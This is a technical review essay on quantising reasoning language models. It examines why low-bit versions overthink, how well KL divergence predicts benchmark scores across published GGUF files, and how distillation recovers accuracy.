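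Calibration text may explain some of the gap between the two methods. As in the 2025 study, GPTQ was calibrated on mathematical reasoning traces and AWQ on general text. When Liu's team calibrated the 3-bit GPTQ version on Wikipedia instead, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.6% to 49.4%, nearly as low as AWQ's. Lian and colleagues found that switching the calibration text for a 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B from Wikipedia to mathematical reasoning also cut the average chain of thought from 30,000 tokens to 12,000 and raised accuracy from 28% to 65%.

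The overthinking category also includes more than overthinking. GPT-5 was told to choose it whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning but was not the final answer. This includes cases where the model found the answer and then changed it, and cases where it kept checking until it ran out of tokens. It may also include cases where the correct number turned up by chance, which is more likely in 23,400 tokens than in 5,200. In a blog post, Lotfi and colleagues add that logical and arithmetic errors stayed roughly flat. Most of AWQ's other 73 extra errors must therefore be in the fourth group, which is where GPT-5 would most likely have put answers that ran out of tokens before the model found a solution.

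The paper gives neither the token limit nor the number of answers that reached it, but many probably did. If the finished answers were about as long as the GPTQ version's, an average of 23,400 tokens would require half of all answers to reach a limit of 40,000, or 28% to reach a limit of 65,536. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Kimi model averaged 63,400 tokens on AIME problems under a limit of 65,536 and got almost none of them right. That case came from quantising the model's running summary of the text instead of its weights.

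Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish between a model that has found an answer but doesn't stop and one that gets stuck in a loop before it has any answer. Both failures became more common in 2-bit Qwen3 models. The 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, and only 24% of its chains of thought finished. The team then added a program that detected repeated text. The program returned the model's answer if there was one and otherwise reran the problem on the 16-bit model. Accuracy rose to 74.2%, though an unknown part of that gain came from the reruns.

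Failure to stop matters less in the larger model. The 2-bit Qwen3-32B finished 84% of its chains of thought on MATH-500 but solved only 65% of the problems, so at least 55% of its errors came from chains it had finished.

### KL divergence within a chain of thought

Lotfi and colleagues next measured where the original 1.5B model and its 3-bit AWQ version differ most. They gave both models the same problem and the same reasoning up to a given position, then calculated the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. They assigned each divergence to the token that the quantised model had sampled at that position, and averaged the divergences for each token that occurred at least 50 times.

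Tokens such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe" had some of the highest averages. Digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols had the lowest, well under 0.02 nats. The paper describes the high group as thinking and branching tokens, but only eight of the 50 tokens in the full group are forms of words on the list of hesitation words that the team used in a later experiment. Most of the others are ordinary words, such as "using", "Since", "The" and "Therefore". Many of these start a sentence or clause, where the text could have continued in several ways.

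A high average for "Wait" does not mean that quantisation made the word more likely. Suppose the original model gives "So" a probability of 0.5, "Wait" 0.3 and a third word 0.2, and the quantised model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.03 nats. If the quantised model then samples "Wait", this 0.03 counts towards the average for "Wait", even though the word has become less likely.

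There is separate evidence that the mix of words changed. High-KL tokens were 0.57 times as frequent as low-KL tokens in the original model's reasoning and 1.15 times as frequent in the quantised model's. Endless rechecking would raise this ratio, whatever caused the rechecking.

Low KL at digits doesn't make the arithmetic safe, either, because a single wrong digit can ruin a solution.

### How much of the pattern follows from the arithmetic of KL

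Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Across positions, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's entropy. Lotfi and colleagues take this as confirmation that quantisation has the most effect where the model is already uncertain.

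Almost any small disturbance to the logits would produce much of that correlation. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the variance approximation gives a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)d^2$, where $d$ is the change in the gap between their logits. Entropy also rises with $p(1-p)$. If quantisation changed the gap by the same amount everywhere, the positions would rank in the same order by KL as by entropy, and the correlation would be 1.

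In practice $d$ varies from one position to the next. Taking logarithms separates its contribution from that of the model's uncertainty:

$$\ln \mathrm{KL} \approx \ln\tfrac{1}{2} + \ln\big[p(1-p)\big] + \ln d^2.$$

If the last two terms vary independently, with standard deviations $a$ and $b$, the correlation between $\ln \mathrm{KL}$ and $\ln[p(1-p)]$ is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which reaches 0.92 when $b$ is about 0.43 times $a$. Such a ratio is plausible for mathematical reasoning because the model's certainty varies so much. When the model is 99.99% sure of the next digit, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0001, and when it gives the digit a 50% chance, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large. A correlation of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that quantisation has a special effect on uncertain positions.

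One could get a baseline by adding random noise of the same size to the original model's logits at every position and recalculating the correlation, but the paper reports no such test. It also does not compare hesitation words with other words at positions of equal entropy, which would show whether quantisation affects hesitation words in particular.

Hesitation words tend to occur where the model is uncertain. Lotfi's team found that at the fifth of positions with the highest entropy, at least one of its 50 hesitation words was among the 20 most likely next tokens two to four times as often as at the remaining positions. This was true of both the 16-bit and the quantised models. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also found that markers of uncertainty and redirection were the most frequent tokens in high-entropy stretches of reasoning. Pruning or another kind of compression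 would probably give high KL at the same words, as Lotfi's team suggests.

A single KL figure averaged over reasoning text therefore mostly reflects changes at points where the text could go several ways, and it contains little information about calculation.

It is less clear why these changes make reasoning longer, since random noise ought to remove a "Wait" about as often as it adds one. Noise in the logits may lengthen reasoning by making unlikely events more common on average. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of starting another check each time it could finish. If noise is equally likely to double or halve the odds of another check, the chance becomes 18.2% or 5.3%, which averages 11.7%. An effect of this size might explain the small increases at 4 bits, but a 4.5-fold increase needs a stronger cause, such as reasoning that gets stuck in a loop.

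### Making hesitation words less likely

To test their explanation, Lotfi and colleagues picked 50 hesitation words by hand, including "wait", "perhaps", "however" and "wrong". At every step they subtracted a constant $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 4, from the logits of those words. At their sampling temperature of 0.6, $\lambda = 1$ cuts the odds of such a word to about a fifth. They describe the penalty as a test of the mechanism rather than a method for everyday use.

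Across six quantised versions of the 1.5B model and five benchmarks, the penalty shortened reasoning by 12% to 23%, depending on $\lambda$, while average accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Making the same words more likely lengthened reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

The 3-bit AWQ version gained most, with its MATH-500 accuracy rising from 47.0% to 61.2% and its average chain of thought falling from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Overthinking errors dropped from 139 to 58, while other errors rose from 126 to 136. So the quantised model could still solve many of the problems it had failed, but its accuracy remained 24 percentage points below the original model's.

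Most of the other accuracy gains in the paper's tables are less convincing. For each version, the team reports the best result from eight values of $\lambda$. Accuracy typically varied between those values with a standard deviation of one to two points, and the best of eight random draws is on average 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. Picking the best $\lambda$ could therefore be enough to produce the gains of one to three points that are typical for the other versions.

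The control experiments are also weaker than they look:

- Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. But that list includes "goalie", "preseason" and "Emoji", which hardly ever occur in mathematics, so the penalty had little to act on.
- Penalising the 50 lowest-KL tokens lengthened reasoning by up to 41% and cost up to 9.5 points of accuracy. That list contains the markers that end the reasoning and the whole output, along with "Final", "Answer" and "boxed", the command that frames a final answer. Making these less likely would hinder any model from finishing.

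The 50 highest-KL tokens are a more useful comparison because they are common words that occur where the model is uncertain about the next token. Penalising them also shortened reasoning at small values of $\lambda$, but accuracy fell at larger values. This favours the hand-picked list over one chosen by KL alone.

Cruder ways of shortening the reasoning tend to reduce accuracy. Lian and colleagues penalised every token that had already appeared, which shortened a quantised Qwen3-4B's reasoning on AIME problems but often lowered its score. Telling the 4-bit version not to restate earlier steps cut its reasoning on programming problems by 30%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

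The penalty experiment is good evidence that hesitation words affect how long a model reasons. It is harder to tell whether quantisation lengthens reasoning by adding such words, because the penalty also shortened the 16-bit models' reasoning by 6% to 10%. If quantisation did add them, the penalty should shorten a quantised model's reasoning by more than the original's. It did so in every quantised version of the 1.5B model (12% to 28%, against 9% for the original) and in the 3-bit versions of the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama. It did not in any quantised version of the 14B Qwen or QwQ-32B, where quantisation had mostly lengthened reasoning little or not at all. This pattern fits the team's explanation, but outside the 1.5B model the differences are only a few percentage points, about as large as the variation between values of $\lambda$.

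## Whether KL divergence ranks quantised models: a test on 69 versions

Publishers such as Unsloth compare their files by KL divergence. In June 2026, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether files with a lower KL divergence also score better on benchmarks. They used 69 published GGUF files: 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a dense programming model from Mistral.

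All four researchers are from ByteShape, a company that publishes models quantised with its own method, ShapeLearn. ByteShape made 18 of the 69 files, so it has some interest in the result. Its 4.15-bit Qwen file has a KL of 0.050 nats, compared with 0.033 for an Unsloth file of the same size, yet the ByteShape file has the highest benchmark score of all 28. A finding that KL doesn't predict scores would therefore favour ByteShape on Qwen, but not on Devstral, where its files have a lower KL than Unsloth's files of similar size.

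The team measured KL on Wikipedia text in windows of 512 tokens. Each file's score is its unweighted average on benchmarks for programming (HumanEval and LiveCodeBench), following instructions (IFEval), calling tools (BFCL) and school mathematics, presented as text (GSM8K) and as pictures (GSM8K-v). Devstral's average also includes MATH-500 and MMLU.

### Scores from 10 bits to 2

The main results are Spearman rank correlations between KL and score. A value of −1 would mean that the file with the lowest KL scores highest, the file with the next lowest KL scores second highest, and so on.

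| Group | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | −0.72 (28 files) | −0.86 (41 files) |
| Near-baseline versions | 0.00 (17 files) | −0.24 (16 files) |
| The other, more damaged versions | −0.80 (11 files) | −0.94 (25 files) |

KL ranks the full set well, but among the near-baseline files the correlation is zero for Qwen and not statistically significant for Devstral (p = 0.36). The averages below, calculated from the paper's list of all 69 files, show why both results can be true.

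| Bits per weight | Qwen: files | Mean KL | Mean score | Devstral: files | Mean KL | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 or more | – | – | – | 6 | 0.002 | 69.9 |
| 5.5–6.2 | 4 | 0.010 | 72.0 | 6 | 0.008 | 69.4 |
| 4.5–5.3 | 5 | 0.016 | 72.3 | 8 | 0.027 | 69.3 |
| 3.8–4.4 | 10 | 0.049 | 72.0 | 5 | 0.047 | 69.2 |
| 3.0–3.6 | 6 | 0.103 | 70.4 | 7 | 0.222 | 65.4 |
| Below 3 | 3 | 0.225 | 67.1 | 9 | 1.179 | 46.7 |

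Nearly all of the drop in score occurs below 3.8 bits. Between about 6 and 4 bits, Qwen's KL rises fivefold but its score does not change. From Devstral's largest files to its 4-bit ones, KL rises more than twentyfold while the score falls by 0.7 points. The strong correlation across all versions therefore comes mostly from heavily quantised files, which people tend to avoid if a larger one fits in memory.

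### How the choice of cut-off affects the result

The near-baseline group contains the Qwen files with a KL of at most 0.064 and the Devstral files with a KL of at most 0.027. Nikolić and colleagues describe each cut-off as a value below which KL and score have no significant correlation (p > 0.10). This is partly circular, because the lack of a significant correlation within the group was one of the criteria for choosing the cut-off. Small groups also meet this criterion easily, since with 16 or 17 files any correlation weaker than about 0.4 has a p-value above 0.10. The Devstral cut-off also splits a cluster of similar 4-bit files, with one just inside at 0.0266 and five just outside between 0.0274 and 0.0286.

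The team acknowledges that the cut-offs are descriptive and adds a check that groups files by score instead of KL. A file counts as near-baseline if it keeps at least 99% of the original model's score. Within this group, the correlation is −0.07 among 18 Qwen files and −0.23 among 22 Devstral files, again not significant.

That removes the circularity but creates another problem, because the check selects files by the score that KL is supposed to predict. Excluding low scores narrows their range, which weakens any correlation. Near the 99% line, chance variation in the scores also affects which files pass. For Qwen, the new rule removed a file with a KL of 0.045 that had scored badly and let in two ByteShape files with KLs of 0.069 and 0.094.

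When the team relaxed the rule, the correlation returned. It was −0.41 for Devstral (p = 0.04) with a loss of up to 2% allowed, and −0.55 for Qwen with up to 2.5%. So KL starts to rank files again once the group includes some that are slightly worse than the original but still much better than the broken 2-bit ones.

One or two files can change these results a lot. Without the two ByteShape files, the near-baseline correlation for Qwen would be about −0.26 instead of 0.00, close to the −0.24 for Devstral, whose near-baseline group has no ByteShape files. But also removing the lowest-scoring file, a 4-bit one from the publisher mudler, would change it to −0.09. The paper's 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral. The team therefore could not detect a correlation but, as it points out, did not show that the correlation is zero.

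### Fourteen versions of the metric

Short windows of Wikipedia text may be the wrong test of KL, so Nikolić and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 versions of the metric. They replaced the mean KL with the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles, lengthened the windows to 8,192 tokens, and tried perplexity and top-1 agreement. They also measured KL on a private set of instructions, chats, programming, mathematics and tool calls, counting only response tokens.

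All 14 predicted the scores over the full set of files, but none did so significantly near the baseline, where the strongest correlation was 0.25 in absolute value. The response-only KL matters most here because it uses the kind of text that the models write in practice. Its correlation near the baseline was −0.03 for Qwen and −0.21 for Devstral.

This answers the objection about Wikipedia, but 14 versions of the metric provide much less evidence than 14 independent tests would. Three of them are the change in log-perplexity, the ratio of perplexities and the difference between perplexities. Because the original model's perplexity is the same for every file, all three rank the files identically and must give the same rank correlation. More importantly, every version is compared with the same benchmark scores. If those scores are too noisy to rank the files correctly, changing the metric can't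 help.

### The volume and direction of changed answers

To explain the result, the team split the flips that Dutta and colleagues had counted in 2024 into gains and losses. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ problems. Let $g$ be the number that the quantised model solves and the original doesn't, and $d$ the number that the original solves and the quantised model doesn't. (The paper calls these "leapfrogs" and "drops".) The quantised model's score is then

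$$S_q = S_{\text{ref}} + \frac{g - d}{N}.$$

Now write $V = g + d$ for the volume, the total number of changed answers, and $f = g/V$ for the direction, the share of them that are gains. Then $g = fV$ and $d = (1-f)V$, so $g - d = (2f-1)V$ and

$$S_q = S_{\text{ref}} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}.$$

The formula is exact for any benchmark that marks each problem right or wrong and weights all problems equally. With 500 problems and 40 changed answers, $f = 0.5$ means 20 gains and 20 losses, so the score stays the same. With $f = 0.4$ there are 16 gains and 24 losses, so the score falls by 8 problems, or 1.6 percentage points.

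The formula also shows when KL could rank files. If $f$ were 0.4 for every version of a model, the loss would be proportional to the volume, and any metric that tracked volume would put the versions in the right order. If $f$ varied around 0.5 from file to file, the volume would say nothing about which file was better. The paper's correlations with KL are as follows:

| Model | Volume, near-baseline | Direction, near-baseline | Volume, all versions | Direction, all versions |
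|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.94 | −0.14 | +0.97 | −0.70 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | +0.55 | −0.41 | +0.92 | −0.86 |

Nikolić and colleagues conclude that KL divergence measures how far a quantised model moves from the baseline, not whether its answers get better or worse. KL correlates closely with the number of changed answers in Qwen and moderately in near-baseline Devstral files. Its correlation with whether those changes are gains or losses is weaker and not significant near the baseline. That correlation is strong across all versions because most changes in badly damaged models are losses.

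Part of the contrast arises because the direction, a ratio of small counts, is measured less precisely than the volume. If each of 40 changed answers has a 45% chance of being a gain, the measured $f$ has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it will often come out above one half. Errors of that size would hide much of the trend even if the true direction got steadily worse as KL rose. Devstral's correlation of −0.41 may not be negligible either, although it falls short of the roughly −0.5 that 16 files would need for significance at the 5% level.

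The paper suggests that direction depends on the task. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so departing from the original model's wording does little harm in programming, whereas in mathematics a small error can make every later step wrong. The paper's results only partly support this. Direction worsened with KL on the picture version of GSM8K (correlations of −0.35 for Qwen and −0.31 for Devstral), but on the text version the correlations were +0.04 and −0.04.

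The same quantised model can improve on one task and get worse on another. *GHOST-Q* (2026) counted gains and losses in models that answer questions about images. A 4-bit version of a Qwen3 model had 77 gains and 14 losses on one test, but 78 gains and 149 losses on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. A general shift towards answering "no" could produce both results if "no" is usually right in the first test. A single number for the model's distance from the original could not have predicted both the improvement and the decline.

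### KL on individual programming problems

Averaging KL over a whole text might hide useful information about particular problems. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measured the KL of each LiveCodeBench response from five near-baseline Qwen files and checked whether the program passed. The geometric mean of KL was 8% to 22% higher on failed problems than on passed ones, depending on the file. However, the KL values for passed and failed problems overlap so much that KL would be a poor way to spot a failure.

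Even this small difference may not reflect damage from quantisation. KL tends to be higher where the original model is uncertain, as the variance formula implies, and a model is probably less certain on harder problems, many of which the original would fail too. A better test would be to take only the problems that the original solves and check whether KL is higher on those that the quantised version gets wrong.

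In a second test, the researchers paired ByteShape's 3.93-bit Qwen file with each of five files from other publishers. On the problems that exactly one of the two files solved (163 to 190 per pair), the response with the lower KL was correct 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The test's design may explain most of this poor result. On Wikipedia text the ByteShape file's KL is two to eight times that of the other five, so the rule presumably chose the other file on most problems. If so, an accuracy of 42% mainly means that the ByteShape file solved 58% of the disputed problems. That reflects the two files' overall scores on this benchmark, not whether KL separates good responses from bad ones. Comparing each response's KL with the average for its own file would be a fairer test. The five pairs also share the ByteShape file, so a lucky run by that file would shift all five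 results in the same direction. In the most extreme pair, the rule was right on 69 of 163 problems, about two standard deviations below an even split.

### Noise in the scores

In the example with 500 problems, the loss of 1.6 points is weak evidence of damage, because chance alone would produce a loss at least that large about 13% of the time. In the test from Kübler and colleagues, the standard error is the square root of the number of changed answers. Here that is about 6.3 problems, or 1.3 points. A true direction of 0.4 would differ from chance by two standard errors after about 100 changed answers, which would take 1,250 problems at this rate of change.

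The 69 files include a natural measure of the noise. Unsloth and bartowski both published Devstral files in six of the same formats, and within each pair the sizes are equal and the KLs differ by at most 0.0003. The pairs should have nearly the same quality, apart from any effect of the publishers' different calibration text:

| Devstral format | KL, Unsloth | KL, bartowski | Score, Unsloth | Score, bartowski |
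|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q6_K | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.0070 | 0.0071 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Q5_K_S | 0.0084 | 0.0086 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0222 | 0.0219 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| IQ4_NL | 0.0279 | 0.0278 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| IQ4_XS | 0.0286 | 0.0284 | 69.7 | 69.1 |

The gaps imply that each file's score has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The scores of all 16 near-baseline Devstral files have a standard deviation of 0.47 points. These scores therefore vary no more than we would expect if all 16 files were equally good, so their order is mostly noise and no metric can reliably predict it.

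The narrow range of KL makes this worse. From the near-baseline Devstral files to those of 3.0 to 3.6 bits, the score falls by about 20 points per nat of KL. Within the near-baseline group, KL has a standard deviation of 0.0085 nats. If the same slope held there, KL would account for a standard deviation of 0.17 points in the scores, against 0.55 from noise, and the expected correlation would be

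$$-\frac{0.17}{\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.55^2}} \approx -0.3.$$

The measured correlation was −0.24, so Devstral's near-baseline result is about what would be expected if KL predicted quality equally well among good and bad files.

Qwen's result is harder to explain this way. Its near-baseline files cover a wider range of KL, so the same calculation gives an expected correlation of about −0.5 if its scores are as noisy as Devstral's. The measured correlation is 0.00, which is about as far from −0.5 as chance would plausibly produce. The averages by size also count against this explanation, because averaging over ten files removes most of the noise and the 4-bit files still score as well as the 6-bit ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably loses little or nothing on these benchmarks until KL reaches about 0.05 nats, so below that level there is hardly any difference in quality for KL to predict.

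Better evidence would need many more problems. If 8% of answers change, measuring a half-point difference with a standard error of a quarter of a point takes about 12,800 problems. Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by dropping problems whose outcome almost never changes. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 problems came out the same way every time. Leaving these out cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the answers that changed in a 4-bit version.

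### The case for trusting KL over benchmarks

*G²PTQ* (2026) instead argues that noisy benchmark scores make KL the more dependable measure, particularly at 4 bits, where the loss of accuracy is often too small for a benchmark to detect.

KL is more repeatable. In *QDA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the same quantised model with different random samples of calibration text, and its KL varied by only 0.5% to 1.6%. But this doesn't show that a quantised model with lower KL gives more correct answers.

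Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, offer some evidence of that kind. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and measured both KL and accuracy. Near the baseline, accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL rose, and it fell faster on mathematics and programming than on finding information in a text. Every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats.

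This conflicts less with the 69-file test than it seems to. In the noise experiment, a higher KL always meant more of the same kind of damage. Published files differ in which matrices they round most heavily and in their calibration text, so two files with the same KL may have lost different abilities. The noise experiment therefore doesn't show that KL can be used to choose between two publishers' 4-bit files. Unsloth's MiniMax-M2.5 comparison was between files from different publishers, and the file with the higher KL did better on two benchmarks. Helcig and colleagues also found that, above about 4 bits, benchmark accuracy could not separate the two bit-allocation methods they compared, which fits the noise estimate for Devstral.

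### Tests with a chain of thought

Nikolić and colleagues ran nearly all their benchmarks with thinking mode off, so the models answered without first writing a long chain of thought. The exception was GSM8K-v, which they ran on the Qwen files with thinking both on and off. With thinking on, KL and score had a significant correlation of −0.51 among the near-baseline files, and direction also worsened as KL rose (−0.52). With thinking off, the correlation between KL and score was −0.43, just short of significance. KL therefore helped to rank the files in the one test that resembles a reasoning model's normal use.

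The paper's text calls this the only benchmark with a detectable correlation among near-baseline files, but its table also marks Qwen's MMLU result as significant, at −0.54. That omission probably matters little. The MMLU prompt asked for only the answer's letter, but Qwen began to reason anyway, so the scoring program often failed to find an answer and marked the question wrong. The score therefore partly measures how often a file's output was in the requested format, and among the more damaged files the correlation had the opposite sign (+0.50). The team left MMLU out of Qwen's average for this reason.

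Two significant results could also be luck, because the table has 16 near-baseline correlations for single benchmarks, and about one in 20 would reach significance even if KL predicted nothing.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test on reasoning models, with answers of up to 81,920 tokens and between 4 and 32 attempts at each problem. They measured KL on chains of thought and answers that the original model had written, and compared 44 pairs of quantised models, each pair made from the same original at the same precision. The version with the lower KL had the higher accuracy in 36 of the 44 pairs, or 82%. Ranking by the error in each layer's output, which GPTQ minimises, gave the right order in 32 pairs.

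Some of these pairs were easy to rank. Among the 3-bit versions of Qwen3.5-9B, for example, AWQ averaged 15.5% and the newer method GSQ 65.2%. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for pairs in which both versions were close to the original, so the 82% can't be compared directly with the near-baseline correlations.

Another of its experiments comes closer, and it uses the same Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the 69-file test. Li's team ran two automatic searches, called greedy search and ASHA, that tried many combinations of quantisation methods and submitted the version with the lowest KL. They also had an AI agent search with the help of KL and of complete long answers. The scores are averages over mathematics, science, programming and following instructions:

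| Precision | Original | Best public version | Greedy search (KL only) | ASHA (KL only) | Agent (KL and long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| W4A8 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| W3A16 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.7 |

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, choosing by KL alone gave a version that scored 1.2 points higher than the best public one and within a point of the original. This is good evidence that a lower KL can mean better reasoning even fairly close to the baseline, although the searches could also use methods that the public versions had not used. At the other two precisions, both searches produced versions that scored below the best public one. Greedy search starts from the public version with the lowest KL and looks for a lower one, so in those cases a lower KL probably went with a worse score. Repeated searches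 by the agent differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so gaps of about a point are hard to attribute to chance.

Results from the same model show what KL can miss. At W4A16, the agent calibrated GPTQ on text that the original model had written, and KL fell by 30%. But when this version wrote 191 long answers to hard problems, 12 of them ran into the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck repeating their debugging steps. A split as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance about once in 28 times. Li's team doesn't report how often the earlier version with the higher KL got stuck, so KL may still have ranked the two versions correctly. It didn't reveal the loops, though, because the evaluator calculates KL on text that the original model has already finished.

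## Training a quantised model to match the original

Two published files of the same model differ in many ways besides their KL divergence, so a correlation between KL and accuracy can't show that one causes the other. A more direct test is to train a damaged quantised model to reduce its divergence and see whether its reasoning recovers.

### Training through the rounding

Quantisation-aware training keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each step the program rounds the copies, runs the model with the rounded weights, calculates a loss and updates the copies. A tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. With a quantisation step of 0.1, moving a weight from 0.234 to 0.235 leaves the rounded value at 0.2, so the true gradient is zero and training would never move the weight. The usual remedy, called the straight-through estimator, calculates the gradient as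 if rounding had a slope of one. Small updates then build up in the copy until it passes 0.25 and the rounded weight jumps to 0.3. Only the rounded weights go into the finished file, so training doesn't make it larger.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the loss $-\ln q_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next in the training text. Distillation runs the original model on the same text and uses the KL divergence from it, averaged over $T$ positions:

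$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_{t,i}\ln\frac{p_{t,i}}{q_{t,i}}.$$

Training changes the quantised model's probabilities $q$, while the original's probabilities $p$ stay fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. In fine-tuning, the gradient is $q_i - 1$ for the actual next token and $q_i$ for every other token.

In the earlier three-token example, the original's probabilities were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the quantised model's were 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. Distillation raises the first logit and lowers the other two, with gradients of −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. If the second token comes next in the training text, fine-tuning raises its logit with a gradient of −0.72, even though the quantised model already gives it too high a probability. Once the two models agree, distillation stops changing the quantised model, while fine-tuning continues to move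 it towards the style of the training text.

### Distillation and fine-tuning at 3 and 2 bits

In January 2026, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, compared the two losses on 3-bit reasoning models. The training text was DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 94,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over AIME-120, MATH-500 and GSM8K, with three runs of each:

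| Version | R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 63.6 | 82.9 |
| Plain rounding | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain rounding, then fine-tuning | 53.1 | 61.5 |
| Plain rounding, then distillation | 55.5 | 73.6 |
| GPTQ without training | 52.4 | 72.0 |
| GPTQ, then fine-tuning | 55.3 | – |
| GPTQ, then distillation | 56.5 | – |

Distillation did better than fine-tuning on both models, but by only 1 to 2.5 points on the 1.5B model, compared with 12 points on Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score from almost zero but still left it 10 points below GPTQ, which needs no training.

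Lv and colleagues suggest that the original model's probabilities give a smoother training signal than single tokens. The source of the training text probably matters too. R1-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to reason from R1's solutions, so training on more of them would not change its behaviour much. Qwen3-4B, which the team classes as trained by reinforcement learning, had learned differently.

The team's full recipe starts from GPTQ, distils, and then adds reinforcement learning. These are its averages over five benchmarks, now including science and programming:

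| Model | 16-bit | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit, full recipe | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1 | 12.6 | 31.7 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 5.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 6.2 | 41.9 |

The paper's best-known figure is for the 3-bit Qwen3-0.6B, whose MATH-500 score rose 44.5 points, from 13.3% with GPTQ to 57.8%. The original model scored 74.0%. The recipe includes reinforcement learning as well as distillation, so not all of that gain comes from reducing KL, and the paper gives no score for this model after distillation alone. On the 1.5B model, distillation accounted for 4.0 of the 6.1 points gained over GPTQ in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone raised the plainly rounded 1.5B model's average only from 10.4 to 10.8, because the model gave too few correct answers to earn much reward.

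Recovery at 2 bits varied widely between benchmarks. The quantised Qwen3-4B reached 78.3% on MATH-500 but solved none of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 48.4% for the original. The quantised model's score on GPQA-Diamond was about what guessing would give. The training text was all mathematics, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

In another experiment, the choice of text made distillation harmful. The team calibrated a 3-bit R1-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics and then distilled it on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. Its MATH-500 accuracy dropped sharply and never returned to its starting level. The loss was the KL divergence from the original, so training presumably reduced KL on Wikipedia text while the model got worse at mathematics. (The paper reports no KL values, and the model may have overfitted to WikiText-2, which is small.) This also matters for published files, because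 most people measure them on Wikipedia text.

### KL and benchmark scores for NVFP4

Nvidia's researchers do report KL. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, retrained models in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, which gives each block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale. For the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super V1, they measured KL and cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) on about 8 million tokens held out from training:

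| Version | KL (nats) | Cross-entropy | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | 0 | 0.408 | 95.8 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| NVFP4 without training | – | – | 91.4 | 32.3 | 62.1 |
| NVFP4, fine-tuned | 0.311 | 0.408 | 94.3 | 41.5 | 63.3 |
| NVFP4, distilled | 0.004 | 0.416 | 94.6 | 45.6 | 64.5 |

The distilled model was slightly worse than the fine-tuned one at predicting the text but better at solving problems, so KL was a better guide than perplexity for choosing between them. The AIME scores average 48 attempts at each problem, so the 4.1-point gap is probably not sampling luck, though the test has only 30 problems.

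The fine-tuned model's KL was nearly 80 times the distilled model's, but it scored only 0.3 to 4.1 points lower. It also beat the quantised model without further training on all three tests. The KL for that untrained version is missing, but Unsloth measured 0.016 to 0.058 nats for a different model in NVFP4. If rounding alone gave Llama Nemotron a KL near that range, fine-tuning raised its KL several-fold while also improving its accuracy.

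Fine-tuning substantially reduced accuracy in models trained with reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron 7B scored 63.5% on AIME 2025 in BF16, 58.7% in NVFP4 without training, 46.1% after fine-tuning and 62.0% after distillation. The fine-tuning text came from an earlier stage of the model's training, and Xin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on it overwrote what reinforcement learning had added later. For each trained version, they took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best benchmark scores. This raises the scores of both trained versions relative to the untrained one, but it shouldn't favour distillation over fine-tuning.

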